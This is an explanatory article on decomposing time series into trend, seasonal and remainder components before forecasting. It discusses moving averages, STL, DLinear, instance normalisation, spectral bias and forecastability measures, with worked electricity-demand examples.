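# Decomposing a time series into several scales before forecasting it

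## What does it mean to decompose a series before forecasting it?

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, usually taken at equal intervals, such as the electricity a town uses each hour or the air temperature every ten minutes. Decomposing a series means writing it as a sum or product of simpler series, called components. The usual components are a trend, which changes slowly; one or more seasonal components, each of which repeats with a fixed period; and a remainder, which is whatever the others leave over. A pattern that repeats every 24 hours counts as seasonal, just as a yearly one does. Many forecasting systems forecast each component separately and then combine the forecasts, because several simple problems may be easier to solve than one hard one.

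Decomposition is much older than its use in neural networks. Alexander Dokumentov, in the multi-author survey *Forecasting* (2020), dates the first attempt to 1847, when the Dutch meteorologist Buys Ballot fitted a polynomial for the trend and a separate constant for each season. *Issues Involved with the Seasonal Adjustment of Economic Time Series* (Bell and Hillmer, 1984) traces the idea's use in official statistics. Work by Persons in 1919 prompted widespread interest in seasonal adjustment, which removes the seasonal component so that a yearly jump in unemployment when schools let out does not look like a recession. In 1954 Julius Shiskin began doing the adjustments on a Univac computer at the US Census Bureau, and agencies could soon adjust thousands of series. The adjusted figures were also useful to forecasters, since some forecasting methods cannot handle a seasonal pattern. But Bell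 and Hillmer argued that seasonal adjustment developed when there were no adequate models of seasonal series, and that once such models existed, its benefit was no longer clear. The same doubt applies to decomposing a series for a neural network that could, in principle, learn a daily cycle from the original data.

### The forecasting task

A forecaster takes the last L values of a series, called the look-back window, and predicts the next H values, called the horizon. *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues, 2026) describes the forecaster as a function from L numbers to H numbers. Training fits the function's parameters to many pairs of windows, each made up of a stretch of the past and the stretch that followed it. With hourly data, L = 336 and H = 96 means using two weeks of history to predict the next four days. Many datasets contain several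 series, such as one for each electricity customer, which researchers call variates or channels.

An iterated forecaster predicts one step, treats that prediction as data and predicts the next, so its errors accumulate. A direct multi-step forecaster produces all H values at once. According to Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, iteration suits short horizons with a very accurate one-step model, and the direct approach suits long horizons or cases where a good one-step model is hard to get. They also suspected that this choice had distorted earlier comparisons, in which Transformers, the attention-based networks behind modern language models, beat older methods over long horizons. The Transformers forecast directly and every other method in those experiments was iterated, so some of the Transformers' advantage probably came from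 the direct strategy and not from attention.

### Adding or multiplying

The additive form, with y for the series, T for the trend, S for the seasonal component and R for the remainder, is

y(t) = T(t) + S(t) + R(t),

with one S for each period if there are several. The multiplicative form is

y(t) = T(t) × S(t) × R(t).

*Time series components*, a chapter of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, recommends an additive decomposition when the seasonal swings stay the same size whatever the level of the series, and a multiplicative one when they grow in proportion to the level. Suppose a town draws 100 megawatts on average and 120 at the evening peak. If average demand doubles, the additive form puts the new peak at 220 megawatts and the multiplicative form at 240. The multiplicative form is more believable if demand doubled because the town has twice as many households, and the additive form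 if it doubled because of a new factory that runs around the clock.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, because log y = log T + log S + log R. A forecaster can therefore take logs, decompose the result additively, and exponentiate the forecast at the end. This requires positive values, which rules out temperatures in Celsius and data centred on zero. Centring is standard in the benchmarks for deep networks, and those networks nearly always use additive decomposition.

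We observe only the total, not its components. Moving one megawatt from the trend to the daily cycle at every hour leaves the total unchanged, so the data alone cannot determine the split. The usual conventions are that the trend is smooth and that each seasonal component averages zero over its period.

### The recipe, with numbers

The forecaster splits the series into components, forecasts each one, and adds the forecasts together. In the textbook version, described in OTexts' *Forecasting with decomposition*, the forecaster repeats the last cycle of the seasonal component and forecasts the rest of the series with any non-seasonal method.

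An invented town has four weeks of hourly electricity demand data, 672 values in all, starting at midnight on a Monday. Its weekly averages are 100.84, 102.52, 104.20 and 105.88 megawatts, each 1.68 above the last. An average over exactly 168 hours covers every hour of the week once, so the daily and weekly cycles cancel and the trend remains. The trend here is a straight line that starts at 100 megawatts and rises by 0.01 megawatts an hour.

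The next step is to subtract the trend and average what is left by hour of the day. Demand averages 20 megawatts above the trend at 18:00 and 15 below it at 04:00. The averages for all 24 hours form the daily component. Subtracting that too and averaging the rest by hour of the week gives, in this simplified example, +4 megawatts at every hour from Monday to Friday and −10 at every hour of the weekend. The daily averaging comes first because a pattern that repeats every 24 hours also repeats every 168, so averaging by hour of the week first would absorb the daily cycle. Subtracting the weekly averages leaves a remainder of about a megawatt either way.

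We forecast the fifth week by extending the line, repeating both cycles and setting the remainder to zero. The table shows three of the 168 hours, in megawatts.

| Hour in week five | Trend | 24-hour part | 168-hour part | Forecast | Same hour in week four | Actual demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 18:00 | 106.9 | +20 | +4 | 130.9 | 130.0 | 132.4 |
| Saturday 18:00 | 108.1 | +20 | −10 | 118.1 | 115.9 | 117.6 |
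| Sunday 04:00 | 108.2 | −15 | −10 | 83.2 | 81.9 | 84.2 |

The obvious alternative is to copy the value from a week earlier, which gets both cycles right without decomposing the series. It does worse here because it misses the week's growth of 1.68 megawatts. It also copies last week's remainder, which made up 0.78 of the 130.0 megawatts on the previous Monday evening, though there is no reason to expect it to recur.

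The method looks better in this example than it would on most real data, because this series is exactly a line plus two fixed cycles plus noise. Real trends bend, and public holidays disrupt the weekly cycle. A real remainder may also contain structure worth forecasting, so the textbook method forecasts the trend and remainder together instead of setting the remainder to zero.

### Where the split happens

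The town's forecaster split the whole history once, before forecasting. This is the classical approach, and OTexts demonstrates it with STL, a widely used smoothing procedure. In an experiment, the split has to use only data up to the forecast date. Otherwise the smoothing mixes later values into the inputs, which is a form of leakage.

A forecaster can instead split each look-back window separately, using only the values inside it. Zeng and colleagues do this in DLinear, a deliberately simple model. It smooths the window with a moving average of 25 values to get the trend, then subtracts the trend from the window to get the remainder, which they also call the seasonal part. It applies a separate linear map to each part and adds the two outputs. The drawback is that the window may be too short to reveal slower cycles. A window of 96 hourly values holds four daily cycles but little more than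 half of a weekly one. If it runs from Monday to Thursday, no procedure could determine from the window alone that 4 of the town's megawatts belong to a weekly cycle and not to the trend.

The decomposition can also happen inside the network. *Autoformer* (2021), a Transformer for long-horizon forecasting, applies a moving average after each of its neural blocks to split the network's intermediate representations of the series. The final forecast is still the sum of a trend part and a seasonal part, but because training shapes the representations being split, these parts need not match a recognisable pattern such as the daily cycle in electricity demand.

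### Measuring the error

The two most common error measures in this literature are the mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average size of the errors, and the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average of their squares. Over the three hours in the table, the decomposition forecast is off by 1.5, 0.5 and 1.0 megawatts, for an MAE of 1.0 and an MSE of 1.17. Copying last week's values gives an MAE of 2.13 and an MSE of 4.65. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so one error of 10 megawatts adds as much to the MSE as a hundred errors of 1 megawatt.

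Published scores are averages over every step of the horizon, every variate and every test window. Researchers first standardise each variate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so the scores are not in physical units such as megawatts. *FreqLite* (2026), which proposes a small linear forecaster, follows the usual practice of computing the mean and standard deviation from the training data only. This keeps information about the test period out of the inputs, and the common scale makes scores comparable across papers. On that scale, a forecaster that always predicted the training mean would have an MSE of about 1 if the test period resembled the training period. On hourly electricity data, 96 steps ahead, Zeng and colleagues report an MSE of 1.588 for repeating the last value and 0.140 for a single linear layer.

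Forecasts are usually tested at horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) traces this protocol to an earlier Transformer, Informer, and warns that a low average error on a fixed set of benchmarks may become the goal of the research instead of a check on it. The warning is fair, because a grid operator may care mostly about the evening peak, and an average over all hours can improve while the forecast of the peak gets worse.

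### Instance normalisation and ablation

Standardising with one mean for the whole training set does not help much when the level of a series drifts. *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting against Distribution Shift* proposed a remedy that many later systems adopted. The method computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each look-back window x and feeds the network (x − μ)/σ. It then multiplies the network's output by σ and adds μ, which returns the forecast to the window's level and scale. The paper's version also applies a learned scale and offset after normalising the input, and undoes them before multiplying by σ and adding μ.

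Instance normalisation is close to being a decomposition. It splits a window into a constant level and everything else, then adds the same level back to the network's output, so the forecast starts from an unchanged level. For the invented town, the level is 105.88 megawatts in the last week and 107.56 in the next, so the network has to predict the rise of 1.68 megawatts from the slope in the window. A system that uses both instance normalisation and a trend component handles some of the same variation twice, which makes it easy to attribute the effect of one to the other.

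The standard way to find out is an ablation, which means removing one part of a model, retraining it with everything else unchanged, and comparing the errors. Berthelier and colleagues ran one on instance normalisation itself. Their backbone, the network that forecasts from the prepared input, was PatchTST, a Transformer that reads the window in short patches. They tested it on customers and dates absent from the training data. On electricity data, with 504 hours of input and a 168-hour forecast, the MSE was 21.33 with ordinary standardisation and 1.02 when each window was standardised by its own mean and spread. These errors are on a different scale from the benchmark scores above. Restoring the learned scale and offset gave 1.01, so practically all of the gain came from subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread. On road traffic data, switching from ordinary standardisation to each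 window's own mean and spread raised the MSE from 6.87 to 8.13. Berthelier and colleagues suggest that traffic levels already differed little between sensors and periods, which left little for the normalisation to correct.

### The test sets

Most of the evidence on decomposition comes from a handful of public datasets that are still in use. For example, *Rethinking Time Series Tokenization from a Frequency Perspective* (October 2026) evaluates on all of those below.

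| Dataset | Variates | Sampling interval | Steps per day | Time covered by 96 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | 7 | 1 hour | 24 | 4 days |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 | 7 | 15 minutes | 96 | 1 day |
| Electricity | 321 | 1 hour | 24 | 4 days |
| Traffic | 862 | 1 hour | 24 | 4 days |
| Weather | 21 | 10 minutes | 144 | 16 hours |

ETT stands for Electricity Transformer Temperature (the transformers are electrical equipment). *Informer* (2020) introduced the dataset, which contains two years of oil temperatures and six measures of load from two counties in China. Electricity contains the consumption of 321 clients from 2012 to 2014, and Traffic contains the occupancy of San Francisco Bay Area freeways in 2015 and 2016. Weather contains readings from a German research institute for 2020. *Informer*'s Weather is a different dataset of hourly records from nearly 1,600 places in the United States,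 so its Weather scores can't be compared with later ones.

Because the series are sampled at different intervals (last column of the table), a forecast 96 steps ahead covers four days of electricity demand but only 16 hours of weather. A look-back window of 96 steps contains four daily cycles of electricity demand but less than one of weather.

All the splits between training and test data follow time order. *Adaptive Patching Is Harder Than It Looks For Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) gives the usual splits, which are 12 months of training, 4 of validation and 4 of testing for ETT, and 70%, 10% and 20% of the record for the other datasets. On Weather, training stops in mid-September and testing begins in the second half of October of the same year. The training data from ETT or Weather alone include each calendar date at most once, which is too little to tell a yearly cycle from a trend.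 A decomposition can reliably find only much shorter repeating patterns there, chiefly daily and weekly ones.

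## Why should the parts be easier to forecast than the whole?

The simplest argument for forecasting a daily cycle separately is that it repeats often, about 730 times in two years of hourly data. Suppose a series is a fixed daily cycle plus noise with standard deviation σ, independent from one day to the next. The mean of the 18:00 values over n days estimates the cycle's value at that hour with a standard error of σ/√n, which is σ/10 for 100 days. Using that mean as tomorrow's forecast gives an error variance of 1.01σ², of which σ² is tomorrow's noise and 0.01σ² comes from the error in the mean. Copying yesterday's value gives 2σ², because the error then includes yesterday's noise as well as tomorrow's.

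The argument weakens if the noise persists, the cycle changes or the forecaster averages only a few days. If the noise at 18:00 has a correlation of 0.5 with the noise a day earlier, 0.25 with the noise two days earlier and so on, the error of the mean rises to about 0.17σ, as if there were only 33 days of data. If the shape of the cycle drifts with the seasons, the older days pull the mean towards an outdated shape. And a forecaster that computes its means from a 96-hour look-back window has only four days to average, which leaves an error of σ/2.

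Even without a decomposition, a network trained on thousands of windows averages over many days, but it has far more to estimate. A linear layer that maps 336 hours of input to 96 hours of output has 32,256 weights, while a daily cycle has 24 hourly means. The decomposition rules out most of the alternatives in advance, which helps a lot when data are scarce and the cycle is fixed, and less as the data grow.

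### A separate model for each component

In the invented town, a straight line was enough for the trend and a table of 24 numbers was enough for the daily cycle. A single model of the whole series would have to be more complicated than the line or the table, because neither can represent both the trend and the cycle.

Feng, Tao and colleagues (*VMDNet*, 2025) apply the same reasoning to neural networks. Their electricity forecaster uses variational mode decomposition to split each look-back window into a chosen number of components, each varying within a narrow band of frequencies. They argue that the components are usually easier to predict than the whole series, so a small network is enough for each one. Sharing weights across components, they argue, would force dissimilar patterns into one representation.

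They tested this with an ablation on Polish electricity demand, forecasting 336 hours ahead. The full model, which has a separate network for each component, had an MSE of 0.231. Forecasting the original series with a single network gave 0.249. Keeping the decomposition but averaging the components' internal representations before a single forecasting network gave 0.274, which is worse than not decomposing. In this model, the split helped only when each component had its own network. But several networks have more parameters than one, and none of the variants gave the original series an equally large network, so some of the improvement from 0.249 to 0.231 may be due to size.

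### What networks learn first

Spectral bias is the tendency of neural networks to fit slow variation earlier in training than fast variation. *Spectral methods* (2026) credits two research groups with observing it at about the same time. If training would otherwise stop before the network fits the fast components, separating them beforehand might help the network learn them.

Gradient descent can learn to use the slow level of a series much faster than it learns to use fast changes. For example, a model might forecast a series with a weighted sum of its last two values, each with variance 1 and with correlation ρ between them. When gradient descent minimizes the squared error, the error in the model's response to the sum of the two values, which reflects the slow level, shrinks like e^(−(1+ρ)t), where t is training time. The error in its response to their difference, which reflects fast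 changes, shrinks like e^(−(1−ρ)t). With ρ = 0.9, the rates are 1.9 and 0.1, so when the first error has fallen to 2% of its starting value, the second is still at 82%.

Neighbouring values of most real series are strongly correlated, so a forecaster's inputs encourage spectral bias in any network. Zeng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting*, showed this for Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a curve for each connection instead of the single weight used in ordinary networks. Earlier theory had suggested that these networks largely avoid spectral bias, but it assumed independent inputs. Using an approximation, Zeng, Wang and Wang derived that the gap between the fastest and slowest learning rates grows with the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the inputs' correlation matrix. In the two-input example,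 that ratio is 1.9/0.1 = 19.

They then trained the networks on synthetic series whose autocorrelation (the correlation of a series with its own earlier values) they could control. The target was the sum of one slow and two faster components, all known exactly. The networks recovered the slow component well throughout, but their errors on the faster two rose steeply with the autocorrelation. With 15 past values as input, they barely recovered the faster components.

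The remedy was to apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the window as a sum of cosine waves, and then standardise each wave's coefficient separately. With three past values as input, the MSE fell roughly tenfold and hardly depended on the autocorrelation. Because the transform neither adds nor removes information, this is good evidence that rewriting a window can help by itself, at least on synthetic data designed so that the fast components matter.

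Much of the benefit of decomposing may come from standardising the parts. In the two-input example, replacing the inputs with their sum and difference (each divided by √2) leaves the learning rates at 1.9 and 0.1. Dividing each of these new inputs by its own standard deviation makes both rates 1. For a linear forecaster trained this way, separating fast from slow variation doesn't speed up learning unless the parts are also rescaled.

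#### Large components hide small ones

A network trained on squared error may also neglect low-energy components because they contribute little to the loss. By Parseval's theorem, the squared error of a forecast is a sum of separate contributions from each frequency. If a series combines a slow cycle of amplitude 10 with a fast one of amplitude 1, their variances are 50 and 0.5, so a forecaster that fits the slow cycle perfectly and ignores the fast one removes 99% of the squared error. Fei, Yi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Amplifier* that high-energy components dominate both the loss and the parameter updates early in training. In their tests on synthetic signals, three forecasters of different designs neglected the low-energy components, whether these were fast or slow.

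*Fredformer* (Piao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) separated the effects of amplitude and speed more directly, by training a Transformer on synthetic series with three cycles. When the slowest cycle was the largest, its relative error fell to about 0.01, while the error for the fastest and smallest cycle stayed near 0.95. Reversing the amplitudes reversed the order of the errors. In this experiment, then, the network learned slow components better only because they were larger. In most real series the slow components are also the large ones, so a bias toward slow components is hard to distinguish from a bias toward large ones.

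Instance normalisation can't fix this, because it divides the whole window by one number and leaves the proportions between components unchanged. Piao and colleagues instead scaled four cycles to equal amplitude before training. This improved the forecasts of the three cycles that the network had learned poorly, though their relative errors remained high. Applying the network directly to the frequencies reduced those errors further.

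#### Neglected, or just unpredictable?

*FreIE* (Sun, Ling and colleagues, 2025) measured the errors of ten forecasting models on ETTh2, a real dataset, in three frequency bands: the lowest 10% of frequencies, the next 40% and the highest 50%. Results for five of the ten models appear here.

| Forecaster | Slow-band error | Middle-band error | Fast-band error | Overall MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
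| FITS | 0.148 | 0.715 | 1.075 | 0.272 |
| TiDE | 0.395 | 0.838 | 0.864 | 0.289 |
| TimesNet | 0.399 | 0.671 | 0.048 | 0.320 |
| DLinear | 0.564 | 0.626 | 1.767 | 0.343 |
| Autoformer | 0.255 | 0.665 | 1.601 | 0.397 |

Every model except TimesNet had its largest error in the fast band, even DLinear, which already separates a trend from the rest. TimesNet, which folds the window into a grid according to its main periods, fitted the fast band almost perfectly. But FITS had the lowest MSE, and Fei and colleagues describe this linear model as essentially a filter that lets only slow variation through. Sun and colleagues attribute TimesNet's higher MSE to overfitting. The band errors must also omit or reweight part of the total error, because otherwise, by Parseval's theorem, TimesNet would have a lower MSE than FITS. For example, they may be low for oscillations of the right size at the wrong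 time.

The best forecast of noise is zero, so a large error in the fast band doesn't prove that a model neglected useful variation. Fei and colleagues found that removing the low-energy components raised the MSE of all four forecasters they tested, which is evidence that some of the neglected variation is useful. *Time series generation with spectrally aligned latent flow matching* (2026) reports a similar pattern in reconstruction, where a model reproduces data it has already seen. On household electricity and weather data, fast variation accounted for a disproportionate share of the error despite its low energy. Unpredictability can't explain that error, but noise might, because it is also hard to compress.

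How much a model's neglect of fast variation harms its forecasts depends on the series. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, point out that slow variation usually contains less noise and more of the main structure, but that in chaotic systems the fast variation can determine where the series goes next. A preference for slow components could therefore be harmless for electricity demand but worsen forecasts of a chaotic system.

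### Measuring forecastability

Designers often justify a decomposition by showing that its components are more forecastable than the original series. The usual measure comes from Goerg (2012), in *Forecastable Component Analysis (ForeCA)*. It starts from the spectral density f(λ), which describes how the variance of a series is divided among frequencies λ and integrates to 1. Forecastability is one minus the normalised entropy of this density:

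Ω(y) = 1 − H(y) / log(2π), where H(y) = −∫ f(λ) log f(λ) dλ,

with the integral running from −π to π. Entropy is highest when the variance is spread evenly over all frequencies, as it is for white noise, whose values are uncorrelated over time. White noise therefore has Ω = 0. *Time Series Forecastability Measures* (2025) recommends the score as a quick check before training a model.

With data, we divide the variance among K frequencies, with a share p(k) at each, and compute

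Ω = 1 + Σ p(k) log p(k) / log K.

This version runs from 0, when all the shares are equal, to 1, when one frequency has all the variance. The table gives its values when there are eight frequencies and the cycle and white noise each have variance 1. The last column gives the lowest MSE that any forecaster could achieve if the noise is independent over time and the cycle is known.

| Series | Shares of variance | Ω | Lowest possible MSE |
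|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 1 at one frequency | 1 | 0 |
| Noise | 1/8 at each | 0 | 1 |
| Cycle + noise | 9/16 at one, 1/16 at each of the other seven | 0.26 | 1 |

Splitting the combined series produces one component that can be forecast perfectly, but the lowest possible MSE for the total is still 1 because the other component contains the noise.

Goerg proved that if two series are uncorrelated at all times, their combination never scores higher than the better of the two. High scores for components are then even less surprising, because any split into two such components produces at least one that scores no lower than the original, whether or not the split improves the forecast. Goerg also noted that the measure captures all the dependence over time only in Gaussian series, so it can miss nonlinear patterns that a network might use.

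The score is still in wide use. *Model-agnostic predictability quantification of multivariable time series* (2026) includes it among six baselines for measuring how predictable a dataset is. *Generalizing Multi-Scale Time-Series Modeling with a Single Operator* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists a forecastability of 0.77 for Electricity, 0.68 for Traffic and 0.38 for ETTh1. The paper's own forecaster had an average MSE of 0.175 on Electricity, 0.458 on Traffic and 0.443 on ETTh1. Electricity had the highest score and the lowest error, but the error on Traffic was slightly higher than on ETTh1 despite Traffic's much higher score.

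A better score after smoothing doesn't reliably mean a better forecast either. In an ablation on ETTh1 at 720 steps, Lee and colleagues measured an MSE of 0.492 with no smoothing and 0.493 with a moving average. Their full model, which learns its scales from the data, reached 0.480. Feng and colleagues similarly warn against choosing a decomposition by quality measures such as reconstruction error, because these ignore what the forecasting network needs.

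### A split adds no information

Computing components from the look-back window may make a good forecast easier to find with limited data and imperfect training, but it can't lower the error of the best possible forecast. Any forecast based on those components is also a forecast based on the window, so an ideal forecaster given only the window could match it. A later section derives an exact version of this result for linear forecasters.

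The town in the previous section is not a counterexample, because its daily and weekly averages came from four weeks of history and so contained information that a four-day window lacks. The benefit came from the longer history, and a forecaster could get it without decomposing the series, for instance by adding the average for each hour of the week as an input.

The same conclusion follows from a property of averages. The forecast with the lowest MSE is the conditional expectation, the average future value given everything known. If I stands for all the information available, and the series is the sum of components A and B, then

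E[A + B | I] = E[A | I] + E[B | I].

The best forecast of a sum equals the sum of the best forecasts of its parts. Hendry and Hubrich (2006), in *Forecasting Economic Aggregates by Disaggregates*, used this identity to compare ways of forecasting inflation, where the components are price indices for different kinds of goods. They concluded that forecasting the total directly loses no accuracy, provided that the forecaster has the components' past values.

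The identity requires the same I throughout. If each component's forecast uses only that component's own past, information can be lost. Imagine a warehouse where every parcel leaves the day after it arrives, and where the number of arrivals varies randomly from day to day with variance 1. The daily workload is arrivals plus departures. Four ways of forecasting tomorrow's workload give these results:

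| Information used | Error variance |
|---|---|
| Past arrivals for arrivals, past departures for departures | 2 |
| Past arrivals and departures for both | 1 |
| Today's total workload only | 1.5 |
| The last 24 daily totals | 1.04 |

Past arrivals don't help predict future arrivals, and the same is true of departures, so forecasting each from its own history is no better than using its average. But today's arrivals are tomorrow's departures, so a forecaster who uses both series can predict the departures, half the workload, exactly. Even forecasting the total from its own history works better than adding the separate forecasts, because each day's total partly reflects that day's arrivals.

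Training the branches to minimise the error of their sum can avoid this loss. If a forecaster has one branch for arrivals and one for departures, the arrivals branch can then learn to output tomorrow's departures. But the branches no longer forecast their own components, and a sum of separate branches still can't represent an interaction, such as a daily cycle whose size depends on the level of the trend.

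In practice the forecaster also has to estimate the models, and this can favour either approach. Hendry and Hubrich found that including the components improved forecasts of euro-area and US inflation in some situations but not in others. In a later paper, *Combining Disaggregate Forecasts or Combining Disaggregate Information to Forecast an Aggregate* (2011), they attribute differences between the approaches to misspecified models and estimation uncertainty. Luetkepohl (2009), in *Forecasting Aggregated Time Series Variables*, reviews complications that invalidate the classical results on which approach is more efficient. These studies mostly concern totals of separately measured series, but a decomposition by scale involves the same trade-off between simpler models and lost information.

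### Errors in the components can cancel or add up

Suppose the forecasts of A and B have errors a and b. The error of the total has variance

Var(a + b) = Var(a) + Var(b) + 2 Cov(a, b).

If the forecast errors of two components each have variance 1, the error of their sum has variance 2 when they are uncorrelated, 3 when their correlation is +0.5 and 1 when it is −0.5. The error variance of the total can therefore differ threefold even when the components are forecast equally accurately.

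Errors in the trend and daily-cycle forecasts can cancel or add up. The division between trend and cycle is partly a convention, so a forecaster may put a megawatt into the trend that belongs in the cycle. The trend forecast is then too high and the cycle forecast too low, and the errors cancel. But an unexpected heatwave may raise both the average level of demand and the evening peak, so that both forecasts are too low at 18:00 and the errors add up.

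Feng and colleagues' method of choosing the number of components ignores the covariances between the components' errors. They fit an autoregression, a linear forecast from the last two values, to each component and add up the variances of the errors, with a penalty for having many components. However, they also compare several candidate settings on validation data before choosing one, which should catch some of the bad choices.

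### How noise acquires a predictable trend

Smoothing can make a component look predictable when the series is not. For example, if a series is independent noise and its "trend" at each step is the mean of the latest 25 values, two neighbouring means share 24 of their 25 values, so their correlation is 24/25 = 0.96. TU Delft's *Appendix on Moving Average (optional)* shows that, in general, the correlation between averages of n values taken k steps apart is 1 − k/n, reaching zero at n steps. Multiplying today's trend by 0.96 gives a forecast that explains 92% of the variance of tomorrow's trend, although no forecast can explain any of the variance of tomorrow's raw value.

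Tomorrow's trend equals today's, minus 1/25 of the oldest value, plus 1/25 of the new one. Only the new value is unknown, so the best forecast of the trend misses by 1/25 of it, an error variance of 0.0016. The remainder is the new value minus the new trend, so its forecast misses by the other 24/25, an error variance of 0.9216. These variances add up to 0.9232, but both errors are multiples of the same new value, so their correlation is +1 and the error variance of the combined forecast also includes twice their covariance, 0.0768. This brings the total to exactly 1, the same as forecasting the noise directly.

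The problem isn't visible in Goerg's score. With 1,000 frequencies, the discrete formula applied to the exact spectrum of this trend gives about 0.35, not far below the 0.38 that Lee and colleagues list for ETTh1. The comparison is rough because the score depends on how the spectrum is estimated, but a trend made entirely from noise can clearly have a respectable score. The trend is also predictable for only 24 steps, because later values are averages that include no past observations. At a horizon of 96, the last 72 steps are therefore as unpredictable as the noise itself.

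A smoothed random series also has waves that are easy to mistake for cycles. This is the Slutsky–Yule effect, which Weisstein, in *Slutzky-Yule Effect*, defines as an irregular oscillation that a moving average may generate even if the original data contain none. In 1927 Eugen Slutsky applied moving averages to lottery numbers and obtained a series that resembled the business cycle. Extending such a wave into the future will give a worse forecast than predicting the mean.

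Removing a trend can create false cycles too. A random walk, in which each value equals the last plus fresh noise, has no cycle. But Nelson and Kang showed in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series* (1981) that subtracting a fitted straight line from a random walk leaves a remainder that appears strongly periodic. Osborn found in *Moving Average Detrending and the Analysis of Business Cycles* (1995) that subtracting a moving average also profoundly changes the medium- and long-run behaviour of a series.

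Nelson and Kang's false cycle is recognisable because its period grows with the length of the record. The spectrum peaks at a period of 0.83 times the sample size, so the false cycle has a period of 83 weeks in 100 weeks of data and 166 weeks in 200. A real daily cycle has a period of 24 hours however long the record is.

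## How is a series split, and who chooses the periods?

Most procedures for splitting a series require knowing how long its cycles are. A moving average needs a window length, and the smoothing procedures STL and MSTL need the periods. The wavelet transform splits a series at scales that double at each step, whether or not they match its cycles. Empirical mode decomposition and variational mode decomposition derive their components from the data, but the user's settings still affect the result.

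### Moving average and subtraction

The simplest procedure, which Zeng and colleagues use in DLinear, takes a centred moving average as the trend, subtracts it from the series, and calls the remainder the seasonal part. The two parts therefore sum exactly to the original, and the user chooses only m, the number of values averaged. The operation takes so little computation that it can be used anywhere in a forecasting system. *Reviving Error Correction in Modern Deep Time-Series Forecasting* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a finished forecast instead of the input, so that a second network can correct slow and fast errors separately.

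A moving average removes a cycle completely if it covers exactly one period, as the 168-hour average did for the town's weekly cycle. If the period is an even number, such as 24 hours, an average of 24 values can't be centred on one of them. The standard solution, given in the textbook chapter *Moving averages*, is to average 25 values with half weight on the first and last. Those two fall at the same hour of the day, so each hour has a total weight of 1/24. The plain 25-point average in DLinear counts that hour twice, so it doesn't quite cancel a daily cycle in hourly data.

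A centred 25-point average needs 12 values on each side, and some of these are missing near the ends of a look-back window. DLinear's code fills the gaps by repeating the first and last values. At the final step, the average therefore counts the last value 13 times and each of the 12 before it once, so a single observation makes up more than half of the trend. This makes the trend least reliable where the forecast begins. If the series contains independent noise with variance 1, the noise in the trend has a variance of 0.04 in the middle of the window and 181/625 ≈ 0.29 at the end.

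### What a 25-point average does to a daily cycle

Averaging a wave produces another wave of the same frequency but a different size. If the frequency is f cycles per step, a centred m-point average multiplies the wave by

H(f) = sin(πmf) / (m sin(πf)),

which is the frequency response of the average. When H = 1, the whole wave goes into the trend, and when H = 0, all of it goes into the remainder. A negative H means that the trend contains an upside-down copy of the wave, and the remainder then has to contain more than the whole wave to make up for it. Lee and colleagues derive the same factor for a trailing average, which uses only current and earlier values. A trailing average also delays the wave by (m − 1)/2 steps, or 12 hours for 25 hourly values.

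A daily cycle has a frequency of 1/24 in hourly data, 1/96 in 15-minute data and 1/144 in 10-minute data. The table shows where a daily wave with an amplitude of 20 megawatts ends up when m = 25, away from the ends of the window.

| Sampling interval | Datasets with this interval | H | Amplitude in the trend | Amplitude in the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | ETTh1, ETTh2, Electricity, Traffic | −0.040 | −0.8 | 20.8 |
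| 15 minutes | ETTm1, ETTm2 | 0.892 | 17.8 | 2.2 |
| 10 minutes | Weather | 0.951 | 19.0 | 1.0 |

In hourly data, 24 of the 25 values make up a full day and cancel out. The extra value lies half a day from the centre, where the wave has the opposite sign, so H is exactly −1/25.

With hourly data, the label "seasonal" is roughly right for the daily cycle but not for the weekly one, since the "trend" keeps 96% of a weekly wave. With 15-minute and 10-minute data, the label is wrong for the daily cycle too, because the trend keeps about 90% or more of the daily wave and the "seasonal" part contains mostly faster variation. Real daily cycles also include shorter waves that give them their shape. In 15-minute data, the trend keeps 61% of a 12-hour wave and 26% of an 8-hour one, so it contains a smoothed version of the daily cycle, and the sharper changes go into the seasonal part.

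The labels "trend" and "seasonal" describe an arithmetic operation, and what each part contains depends on the sampling interval. This makes ablations harder to interpret. Removing a forecaster's seasonal branch eliminates the daily cycle on ETTh1 but leaves most of it on ETTm1, which records the same electrical transformer four times as often. Averaging the ablation results over the two datasets would therefore combine two different experiments.

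A longer average would help remove the daily cycle from 15-minute data, but a 96-step window covers only one day, so a full-day average would need values from outside the window at almost every point. In the Weather dataset, 96 steps cover less than a day. A longer average also doesn't always remove more of a cycle. In hourly data, a 24-point average removes the daily wave completely, but a 36-point average leaves an inverted wave with 21% of the original amplitude.

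### STL

Robert Cleveland and three colleagues published STL (seasonal-trend decomposition using loess) in 1990. Loess smooths a series by fitting a line or a constant to the values around each point, giving the most weight to the nearest values. STL estimates the seasonal component from the data minus the trend, then the trend from the data minus the seasonal component, and repeats.

Sim, Kim and Bae (2022), in *CRU*, describe this inner loop in six steps. For hourly data with a period of 24, they are:

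1. Subtract the current estimate of the trend, which is zero on the first pass.
2. Sort the result into 24 subseries, one for each hour of the day. Smooth each with loess and extend it by one day at both ends.
3. Put the smoothed values back in time order. Apply moving averages of 24, 24 and 3 values, then loess, to isolate any slow variation that remains in them.
4. Subtract this slow variation from the smoothed values to get the seasonal component.
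5. Subtract the seasonal component from the original series.
6. Smooth the result with loess to get the new trend.

The moving averages in step 3 shorten the series by 23, 23 and 2 values, which together equal the two extra days from step 2. Without steps 3 and 4, the same variation could be assigned to either the trend or the seasonal component. For example, a rise over several weeks could go into the trend or into all 24 subseries at once.

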